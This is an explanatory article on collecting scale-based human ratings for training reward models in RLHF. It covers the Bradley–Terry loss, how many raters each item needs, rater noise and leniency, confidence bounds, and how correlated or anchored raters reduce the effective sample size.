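# How many raters, and how independent: collecting scale-based human feedback to learn a group's preferences

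## How people's ratings become a preference model

Scale-based human feedback consists of ratings that people give to an AI system's output on an ordered scale of three or more points. Developers use these ratings to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgments of its answers and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

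*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's appeal to the fact that people find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes one good. The reward model then uses a limited number of these judgments to score answers that nobody has rated. It can learn only what the ratings contain, which depends on how many people rated each answer, what scale they used, and whether they rated separately.

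### One item, from the rater to the dataset

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and the language model produces two answers. Answer A sympathises and proposes one practice run before bed. Answer B tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Lambert uses a similar pair to show how answers can differ in style. The prompt and its two answers form an item, the unit that people rate. An item can also be a single answer or a survey question.

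A rater can mark this item in two ways. In a single-answer rating, the rater marks each answer separately, for example from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and might give A a 4 and B a 3. In a comparative rating, the rater gives one mark for how much better one answer is than the other. On a five-point scale where 1 means A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means B is much better, the same rater might choose 2.

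Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip maker NVIDIA collected both kinds of rating for the same items in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their raters first marked each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted raters to choose a side, though raters could declare both answers invalid. The two kinds of rating agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in the answers' helpfulness scores and the comparative mark. But where two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because comparison picks up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

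The developer stores the mark with the prompt and the answers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) recommends also storing a pseudonymous identifier for the rater, because without it nobody can later tell whether two marks came from the same person.

If several people rated the item, the developer has to combine their marks or train on all of them. At NVIDIA, three to five raters marked most items. The researchers kept the three marks closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They threw out the 10% of items on which even those three marks spanned more than two points. For example, they would throw out an item with marks of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect and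 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. It was bound to rise somewhat, because the procedure removes marks and items on which people disagreed. Whether the procedure also improves the data depends on why they disagreed.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Most developers next reduce the mark to a record of which answer won, and fit the reward model to that. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their two scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Then

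P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability near one. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

To fit the scores, the developer needs a penalty, or loss, for each recorded choice. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater actually chose:

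loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

If a reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose B. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss over all recorded choices. A choice of A therefore widens the gap a little, and a choice of B narrows it by more, because the model gave B a lower probability.

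If five people rate the item and three prefer A, the average loss at a gap of 0.8 is 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the predicted probability is 0.6, the share of raters who chose A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Training on all five choices therefore moves the gap from 0.8 towards 0.41, although a real network cannot fit each pair separately, because the same parameters score every answer in the dataset. If the developer had stored only the majority verdict, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and a three-to-two vote would have the same effect as a five-to-zero vote.

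Errors in the gap matter because the last stage of training amplifies them. That stage maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original model produced A and B equally often and β is 5, the new model produces A about eight times as often as B when the gap is 0.41, and about 55 times as often when it is 0.8.

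Bradley–Terry is the conventional choice, but developers have alternatives. In additional tests on two datasets, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models built as ordinary classifiers generally did better. Single-answer ratings suit regression, in which the model learns to predict the rating itself. Wang and colleagues compared regression with Bradley–Terry on matched data, using a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, plain Bradley–Terry 91.5, and a Bradley–Terry version that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7. A combination of regression and the weighted version scored highest, at 94.1. These are small differences on one benchmark, and the researchers trained all the models on ratings they had already filtered for agreement.

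### Raters per item, items, people and scale points

Four numbers describe a collection of ratings: the number of raters per item (K), the number of items (N), the number of people in the rater pool (M) and the number of points on the scale (G). The grid below shows invented single-answer ratings from 1 to 5. A dash means the person did not rate the item.

| Rater | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
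|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | – | 2 | – |
| Chloe | 4 | – | – | 3 |
| Dev | – | 5 | 3 | – |
| Ema | – | 5 | – | 4 |
| Femi | – | – | 3 | 2 |

Each column has three marks, so K is 3. There are four items (N = 4), six people (M = 6) and five scale points (G = 5), and the developer has paid for K × N = 12 ratings.

"More raters" can mean two things. If six new people join and the twelve ratings are spread over all twelve people, M doubles to 12 while K stays at 3. The ratings then come from more people, but each item still has only three. If the original six people instead rate every item, K doubles to 6 while M stays at 6, and the total rises to 24 ratings. The developer then knows more about what these six people think of each item, but nothing about what anyone else thinks.

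K equals M when every rater rates every item. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) built a dataset like this from questions on social attitudes in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*. Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered 1,020 items, a few of them repeats, on a scale from −5 to 5. So K and M are both 39, N is 1,020 and G is 11, for a total of 39,780 ratings.

Large datasets usually have many items but only a handful of ratings of each, often from a small pool of people who share the work unevenly. In most of the papers on language models that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. In one early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Such a dataset mostly reflects the preferences of those 20 people, however large N becomes. It also matters who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared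 pools of raters and found large disagreement between them on individual items.

### A correct answer or a population's preferences

How a developer should use the grid depends on whether the items have correct answers. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The first has a right answer, and a rater who marks a wrong one highly has made a mistake. Each mark is then the correct value plus an error, and averaging the marks largely cancels the errors if they are independent and do not all lean the same way. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) links this case to research on "epistemic democracy", the use of votes to settle questions of fact.

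Raters can't be wrong about the poems, at least not in the same sense. The goal is to learn the population distribution, meaning the share of the whole population of interest that would give the item each score. Kagrecha and colleagues define this distribution by the values that the shares of raters scoring the item at or below each point on the scale approach as the number of raters grows without limit. Asking more people gives a more accurate estimate of how opinions vary, but it does not remove the variation.

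Item 2 in the grid received a 1 and two 5s. If the item has a correct answer, Ana's 1 is probably a slip, and a developer is right to outvote it or discard the item as unreliable. If the item is a matter of taste, the 1 is evidence that part of the population dislikes an answer that others like very much. In that case, deleting the 1 would misrepresent the population, and so would the average of 3.7, since none of the three raters gave a 3 or a 4.

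The Bradley–Terry formula is the same in both cases, which makes the choice easy to overlook. A predicted probability of 0.6 can mean that A is the better answer and raters recognize this six times out of ten, or that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. Replacing the split vote with a confident verdict for A corrects an error on the first reading, but on the second it drops the preferences of 40% of people from the data. Standard practice, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, follows the first reading by treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth.

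Researchers have increasingly questioned that assumption. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later found that raters' disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted with more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it.

Still, not all disagreement about matters of taste is informative, because careless raters can give the same three marks as raters whose tastes differ. When Kagrecha and colleagues asked the same people some of their questions twice, the second mark differed from the first by an average of 1.5 points on the eleven-point scale.

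Many items also mix questions of fact and taste. A single mark for a summary's overall quality, for example, covers both whether it is accurate and whether it is dry. Kirk and colleagues found that some developers gave raters detailed rules to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible, while others told raters to interpret the criteria as they saw fit. Several projects with detailed rules still had low agreement among raters. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which approach they are taking, since nobody can tell from the marks afterwards.

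A developer who wants to learn a group's preferences needs the population distribution, and three ratings per item give only a very rough idea of it. Kagrecha and colleagues judged that their experiment needed about forty raters per item, a scale of about ten points, and people who answered without seeing each other's ratings. The last condition is meant to make raters independent, so that for a given item, one rater's deviation from the population's view carries no information about another's. Few collections come close to meeting all three conditions, so developers need to know how much of a population's preferences they can recover from a given K, G and degree of independence between raters.

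## What several ratings of the same item reveal

A mark of 3 out of 5 might come from a generous rater who dislikes the answer or from a strict one who quite likes it. Statisticians deal with this by treating a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = population mean for the item + rater's leniency + rater's own view of the item + momentary error.

The population mean is the average mark the item would get if everyone in the population rated it. Leniency is how far a person's marks are above or below other people's across all items. A rater's own view is a lasting like or dislike of this item, beyond what the population mean and the rater's leniency predict. Momentary error is the part of a mark that would change if the same person rated the item again on another day, for example because of tiredness or a slip of the mouse.

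Suppose the population mean for an answer is 3.5 and Ana usually marks half a point higher than other people. She likes this answer less than most people do, which lowers her mark by 1.5 points, and a good mood raises it by half a point. Her mark is 3.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. Real ratings fit this sum only roughly, since raters have to choose whole numbers and can't go above 5.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar decomposition, adapted from survey research and psychological testing. For items with a correct answer, the paper adds an error that a difficult or ambiguous item causes in every rater. Averaging over more raters cannot remove this error, because they all make it. For matters of taste, the population mean is itself worth estimating.

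### Which parts a dataset can separate

| Ratings collected | What a developer can estimate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One rating of one item | None of the parts | All four parts |
| Several people rate one item once | Population mean, total spread around it | Leniency, own view, momentary error |
| The same people rate many items once | Also each rater's leniency | Own view, momentary error |
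| The same people rate many items, some of them twice | All four parts | Changes of mind, momentary error |

Leniency shows up once the same people have rated many items, but its meaning is unclear. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* could not determine whether people who gave high marks throughout found most voices attractive or merely used the scale differently. A developer who subtracts leniency as a bias may be subtracting a real preference. Comparative ratings partly avoid the problem because leniency raises both answers equally and cancels out, but a habit of choosing extreme marks does not cancel out.

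To separate a rater's own view from momentary error, researchers need the same person to rate the item again. If Ana gives an answer a 3 today and a 3 next week, her low mark probably reflects a settled view. If she gives it a 3 and then a 5, at least one mark contains some error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes the same limit in an experiment with language models as raters. With one observation of each combination, the most specific interaction cannot be separated from residual error. Psychologists who study taste therefore repeat their sessions. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people judged artworks or faces twice, and the researchers fitted a model with separate terms for the judge, the picture, the session and each pair of these.

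The size of each part depends heavily on the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's first and second ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87, and two different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Leniency doesn't affect these correlations, because adding a constant to all of someone's ratings leaves the correlations unchanged. The correlation between people therefore estimates the shared part of the remaining variation, and the correlation within a person estimates that part plus the person's own views. For dominance, about 37% of the remaining variation was shared, 25% was private opinion and 38% was momentary error. For gender, the split was roughly 79%, 8% and 13%. These estimates assume that all raters spread their ratings equally widely over the scale.

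Differences in leniency can also be large. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed a benchmark in which three people rated emojis that language models had produced for sentences. Differences in the raters' overall leniency accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors, and their differing reactions to particular sentences accounted for another 22.9%. Residual noise made up 32.6%, and differences between the sentences made up 7.3%. In a separate calculation that included the language models, differences between the models, which the benchmark is meant to measure, explained 0.7% of the total variation. Leaving out one of the three raters could change which model came first, and one model ranged from first place to last.

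### Precision as the number of raters grows

The precision of an estimate depends on K. Suppose the raters are a random sample of the population and rate independently. Correlated raters provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose also that 10% of the population would give an answer a 1, 15% a 2, 15% a 3, 35% a 4 and 25% a 5. The population mean is 3.5, and 60% of people favour the answer, meaning they would give it a 4 or a 5. The standard deviation s, a measure of how far individual ratings typically fall from the mean, is 1.28 points.

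The average of K ratings has a standard error of s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the individual ratings. Except with very few raters, the average lands within two standard errors of the population mean about 95% of the time. The standard error is 0.74 points for three raters and 0.20 points for forty. With three raters, the average could easily be 2.5 or 4.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters.

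If a share p of people favour the answer, the standard error of an estimate from K raters is √(p(1 − p)/K), which is 28 percentage points for three raters and 8 for forty. If two of three raters favour an answer, the 95% confidence interval for the population's share runs from about 9% to 99%. If 24 of 40 do, it runs from about 43% to 75%.

The spread of opinion is harder to estimate than the mean, and a single rating contains no information about it. When ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the relative error in the standard deviation estimated from K raters is about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 50% for three raters and 11% for forty. With three ratings per item, a developer can hardly tell an item that divides people from one on which they broadly agree.

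The precision of a subgroup's mean depends on how many of its members are among the raters. A group that makes up a quarter of the population supplies about ten of forty raters. If its members' ratings vary as much as everyone else's, the standard error of its mean is 0.41 points. The standard error of the gap between the group's mean and that of the other thirty raters is 0.47 points, so the developer would usually miss a real difference of half a point. With three raters, there is a 42% chance that no member of the group rates the item.

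Even a well-measured subgroup may explain little of the variation in ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed how labels varied with item wording and rater characteristics, and concluded that much of the variation may come from individuals' reactions to particular items. Only about half of the effects that survived in its models appeared in both of the models it compared. If so, knowing a rater's demographic group is a weak substitute for asking more people about the item.

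### When the majority of raters is wrong

Developers often keep only the majority verdict. For an item that 60% of the population favours, the majority of three raters points the wrong way if one or none of them favours it. The probability is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.35.

The error is still 32% with five raters and about 10% with 41. Going from three raters to five raises the cost of the item by two-thirds but lowers the error by less than four percentage points.

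Unanimous panels are more reliable than split ones, but they are wrong more often than one might expect. If 60% of the group favours an item, three independent raters will all favour it with probability 0.6³, or 22%, and all oppose it with probability 0.4³, or 6%. So when all three agree, they contradict the group's majority about 23% of the time.

The risk of a wrong majority depends on how evenly the population is divided. If 90% of people favour an item, the majority of three raters is wrong only 3% of the time, and more raters would add little. If 55% favour it, even 41 raters get the direction wrong about 26% of the time. A dataset with three ratings per item can therefore be reliable on lopsided items but little better than chance on close ones, and the developer cannot tell from three ratings which kind an item is. A reward model that learns from many items can offset some of these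 errors, which is the argument for spreading a budget over many items with one rating each.

### The whole distribution

The share of people who favour an item can also hide how they differ. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on the abortion policy might cluster at the extremes and opinions on the traffic policy near the middle. The developer needs the whole distribution of opinions in the population to see this difference.

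One way to describe it is by cumulative shares, the shares of people who would score the item at or below each point on the scale. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest error in any of them. If K independent raters supply the estimates, then for any margin ε,

P(largest error > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Kε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for K gives K = ln(40)/(2ε²). To be within 0.1 at every point on the scale, the developer needs about 185 raters. With 40 raters, the guaranteed margin is about 0.21, so if the developer estimates that 30% of people would give 2 or less, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

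The guarantee is the same for every distribution and every number of scale points, so it overstates how many raters a coarse scale needs. A two-point scale has only one cumulative share to estimate, and about 96 raters would be enough to estimate it to within 0.1.

The number of raters needed does grow with G if the developer wants to estimate the share of people who would give each score, such as exactly a 7. A common measure of the overall error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in these shares. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, keeping this distance at 0.1 on average takes about 16 × (G − 1) raters, or 16 on a two-point scale, 64 on a five-point scale and 159 on an eleven-point scale. These numbers are for the average error, so they are not directly comparable with the 185 raters for 95% confidence.

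The two needs differ because every rater helps estimate every cumulative share, by scoring either at or below a given point or above it. The share for a single score depends on the few people who chose exactly that score, and forty raters on an eleven-point scale leave fewer than four per point on average. If chance puts too many people at 7 and too few at 8, both shares are wrong, but the cumulative share up to 8 may still be right. *On the Structure, Covering, and Learning of Poisson Multinomial Distributions* (2015) states that the largest cumulative error never exceeds the total variation distance, and that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality lets us learn any distribution by the cumulative measure. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) explains that with infinitely many possible scores, no number of samples keeps the total variation distance small for every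 distribution.

The cumulative measure is usually enough for a developer who wants to know whether people lean high or low, because mistaking a 7 for an 8 matters less than mistaking it for a 1. The share of ratings at each score matters when one score has a special meaning, such as "unacceptable".

The table gives the precision of each target for the example item. The first two columns of results and the subgroup column show standard errors, and the subgroup makes up a quarter of the population. In the majority column, a coin toss settles ties.

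| K | Mean (points) | Share in favour (percentage points) | Chance of a wrong majority | Relative error in spread | Subgroup mean (points) | 95% margin for all cumulative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 49 | 40% | No estimate | No member 75% of the time | No guarantee |
| 3 | 0.74 | 28 | 35% | 50% | No member 42% of the time | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 22 | 32% | 35% | No member 24% of the time | 0.61 |
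| 10 | 0.41 | 15 | 27% | 24% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 8 | 10% | 11% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 5 | 2% | 7% | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Ten raters give this item's mean rating to within about 0.8 points at 95% confidence, which is enough to tell a well-liked answer from a widely disliked one. Forty raters give a useful mean and a fair idea of the spread, but only a rough picture of the distribution.

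### How steady one person's answers are

The s in these formulas includes momentary error, which is substantial in studies that ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

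With ten people and 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points. Some of the cases that didn't count as agreement were moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. The researchers still thought the weaker preferences were too inconsistent to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the stronger ones.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, followed people for longer, asking them in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the cases throughout. For each repeated case, they measured stability as the percentage of a person's answers that favored the patient that person chose more often, so it could not fall below 50%. In the larger of their two studies, stability was about 99% on three cases where nearly everyone agreed and between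 86% and 88% on three that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six cases.

The two studies' percentages are closer than they look. Someone who chooses the same patient on 86% of occasions gives matching answers on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time, because either answer can differ from their usual choice. The rest of the difference could come from the subject matter, the tie option or the small number of people in the chatbot study.

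Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers in the kidney study. Boerstler and colleagues excluded sessions in which participants failed an attention check, and people took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one divisive case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each patient's circumstances. Answers were less stable when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. On the divisive cases, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43. The Bradley–Terry model would predict this for a single person, because a small gap between two scores makes the choice nearly random.

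People answer more consistently on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, whereas two ratings chosen at random would be that close only about half the time. But agreement between people was modest, at 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that disagreement must therefore have come from consistent differences in how people judged the pairs.

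### Averaging away error but keeping disagreement

Two different populations can produce the same 60/40 split. In the first, everyone is almost indifferent between answers A and B and chooses A 60% of the time. In the second, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. If each person answers only once, both populations produce results with the same probabilities, so we could not tell them apart even with ten thousand raters. If each person answers twice, people in the first population give matching answers 52% of the time, while people in the second always do.

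A chatbot that always gives answer A would not disappoint anyone much in the first population, but 40% of people in the second would always get the answer they like less.

Averaging ratings across people largely cancels their lasting disagreements as well as their momentary errors. Developers want this from a mean, but it doesn't show the disagreement that still exists in the population.

Adding more raters doesn't remove momentary error from the distribution. The population distribution consists of the marks people would give, including their errors, which widen it. A larger sample only estimates that widened distribution more precisely. To see people's settled views, a developer has to average each person's ratings of the item first, then look at how those averages differ.

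Suppose forty people rate the example item twice, and their two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6. Then 60% of the variance of 1.65 comes from lasting differences between the raters' views, and 40% is momentary error. The standard deviation of the lasting views is 1.0 points, compared with 1.28 for single ratings. The second round lowers the standard error of the mean only from 0.20 to 0.18, while forty new people would have lowered it to 0.14. So repeats are a poor way to estimate the mean, and a developer should use them to find out how much of the disagreement is real. A modest number of repeated items may be enough if they are typical of the rest.

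An average rating can be highly reproducible even when individual raters disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of images from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, yet individual participants' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.40 on average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found similar reproducibility in people's overall preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, with split-half reliabilities of 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. Such figures show that the developer has collected enough data to estimate the average preference, but not whether the population agrees or is deeply divided.

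Discarding outlying ratings, as NVIDIA did, is riskier than averaging, because you can't tell from a single rating whether it is a mistake or a minority opinion. One way to find out is to ask the raters. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 items according to whether one sentence followed from another, and explained each label. They later judged their own and each other's explanations without knowing who had written them. Afterwards, many items with several labels were left with one, so some of the apparent differences in interpretation had been mistakes, but real differences remained on other items.

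Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data with two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When they counted only labels that the raters themselves later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The first result is partly circular, since the researchers used the labels to identify ambiguous items. But the reversal suggests that raters who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items mostly stood by their answers, so a developer who changed those labels to match the consensus would have overwritten opinions the raters still held.

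When someone answers a repeated item differently, it can be hard to tell whether the difference is noise, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger kidney study in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' circumstances over the sessions, which looks like a change in how they decided, while others varied without any clear pattern. Averaging a person's answers over all the sessions would suit those who varied without a pattern, but for someone who had settled on a different rule, it would mix their current view with one they have given up.

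## What is lost when raters' answers are not independent

For an answer that people rate 3.5 on average, with the spread of opinion described earlier, forty raters are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.4 points. That margin holds only if the raters are independent. If they have seen one another's marks, or have all followed the same hint, some of their errors are in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel those errors.

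Independence applies to different raters' ratings of the same item. Across items, their ratings are correlated because most people rate a good answer above a bad one, and a developer wants to measure this shared preference.

### The effective number of raters

Call the gap between a person's mark and the population mean for the item that person's error. For a matter of taste it is not a mistake, only a distance from the average. Let s² be the variance of these errors and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The variance of the sum of K ratings has one term for each rater and one for each ordered pair of raters, which gives Ks² + K(K − 1)ρs². Dividing by K² gives

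variance of the average = (s²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

For independent raters, the variance would be s² divided by their number. The number of independent raters who would give the same precision is therefore

effective number of raters = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

As K grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Raters per item (K) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
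| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 22.5 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Upper limit | None | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors can make their average much less precise. Each error can be treated as a shift shared by all raters of the item plus a part specific to the rater, with the shift accounting for a tenth of the variance. For the example answer, where s is 1.28 points, the shift would typically be about 0.4 points. Forty raters would then give only as much precision as about eight independent raters, and the standard error of their average would rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

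The developer can't see this in the forty marks. A shift that affects all raters equally adds no disagreement, so the standard error calculated from the spread of the marks would still be about 0.19. Measures of agreement between raters would even improve, because the marks for each item would be closer together than those of independent raters.

Correlations often differ from pair to pair, in which case ρ is their average. Suppose forty raters work in ten groups of four, and errors correlate at 0.5 within a group but not between groups. Each rater's errors then correlate with those of only three others, so the forty raters are equivalent to 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16 independent raters.

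The formula covers shifts that would average out to zero if the developer repeated the data collection many times. Some influences instead shift ratings in the same direction every time. The average is then biased as well as imprecise, so the effective number of raters understates the error.

### How early answers change later ones

People who see a number before making a judgment tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) cites estate agents whose valuations of homes moved with false listing prices. Ratings can be anchored in the same way. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how its writer went online to give a restaurant an average rating and saw another customer's rating just before giving his own.

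Suppose that every later rater of the example answer sees the first person's mark and moves 30% of the way towards it. If the first mark is a 1, the later marks average 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.75. If it is a 5, they average 3.95. Adding raters does not reduce this difference, so the average of the later marks is never more precise than that of 11 independent raters. The spread of the later marks also shrinks, from 1.28 points to 0.90, which makes the population look more united than it is.

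Showing raters the running average does less lasting harm, because later raters pull it back towards the population mean, though slowly. If each person gives equal weight to their own view and to the average so far, the first of forty raters has about 18% of the weight in the final average, instead of 2.5%.

Conformity is a different process, in which people know their own view but report something closer to everyone else's. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, actors unanimously gave a wrong answer about the length of a line, and participants went along with them on about a third of the trials. Participants conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately. Letting raters answer privately online should therefore help reduce conformity, but it doesn't help with anchoring, because seeing a number on the screen can be enough to cause it.

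A cascade occurs when later raters have good reason to ignore their own impressions. Economists worked out the logic in the early 1990s. Suppose one of two answers, A, is factually correct, and each rater's private impression is right 60% of the time. Raters decide one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

The first rater has only their own impression to go on, so they report it. Suppose it is B, and the second rater also has the impression B and reports it. The third rater has the impression A, but can infer from the two verdicts that both earlier raters had the impression B. If each impression has a 0.6 chance of being right, the odds in favour of B are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.4/0.6), or 1.5 to 1, so a sensible rater reports B. The fourth rater knows that the third would have reported B whatever their impression, and so learns nothing from that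 verdict. This leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, so they also report B, as does everyone after them.

The same five people can produce opposite results. Three of them have the impression A and two have the impression B.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions, one order | B | B | A | A | A | 3–2 for A |
| Verdicts in that order | B | B | B | B | B | 5–0 for B |
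| Impressions, another order | A | A | B | B | A | 3–2 for A |
| Verdicts in that order | A | A | A | A | A | 5–0 for A |

If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. This assumes that a rater whose impression exactly balances the earlier evidence follows that impression. Eventually a pair agrees, and all later raters give the same verdict. That verdict is wrong with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. The majority of 41 independent raters with the same impressions would be wrong only 10% of the time. A cascade of any length does slightly better than five independent raters, whose majority is wrong 32% of the time.

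This reasoning fits questions of fact better than questions of taste. Other people's marks for a poem are no evidence of whether Ana likes it. Still, Salganik and Watts give two reasons why people follow others in matters of taste: popularity is a convenient sign of quality when there are too many products to try, and people enjoy having songs and books in common with others. Raters who find two answers almost equally good, and who would give different marks on different days, may also be easily swayed. On a scale with many points, they can move towards the earlier marks without copying them, so their marks still reflect some of their own view.

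### Experiments with visible ratings

To find out how much early arrivals matter, researchers would have to repeat the same events several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In two successive experiments, 14,341 people visited a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose a song, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. In each experiment, each world had about 700 visitors and the independent group had about 1,400.

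In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded came first. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song gets all the downloads, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. It was 0.19 for the independent group in the second experiment.

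The hits also differed from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the differences between worlds stayed fairly stable as visitors arrived, so they didn't expect more visitors to change the result. Differences between groups of independent visitors would be sampling error and would shrink as the groups grew.

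Salganik and Watts describe a third experiment, which tested whether the earlier results depended on the participants being teenagers. Its 2,930 participants were older, more often male and more international than those in the second experiment, and had somewhat different tastes. Visible downloads again made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. The unpredictability seems to have been lower than before, though. The researchers suspect this was because people listened to about twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed.

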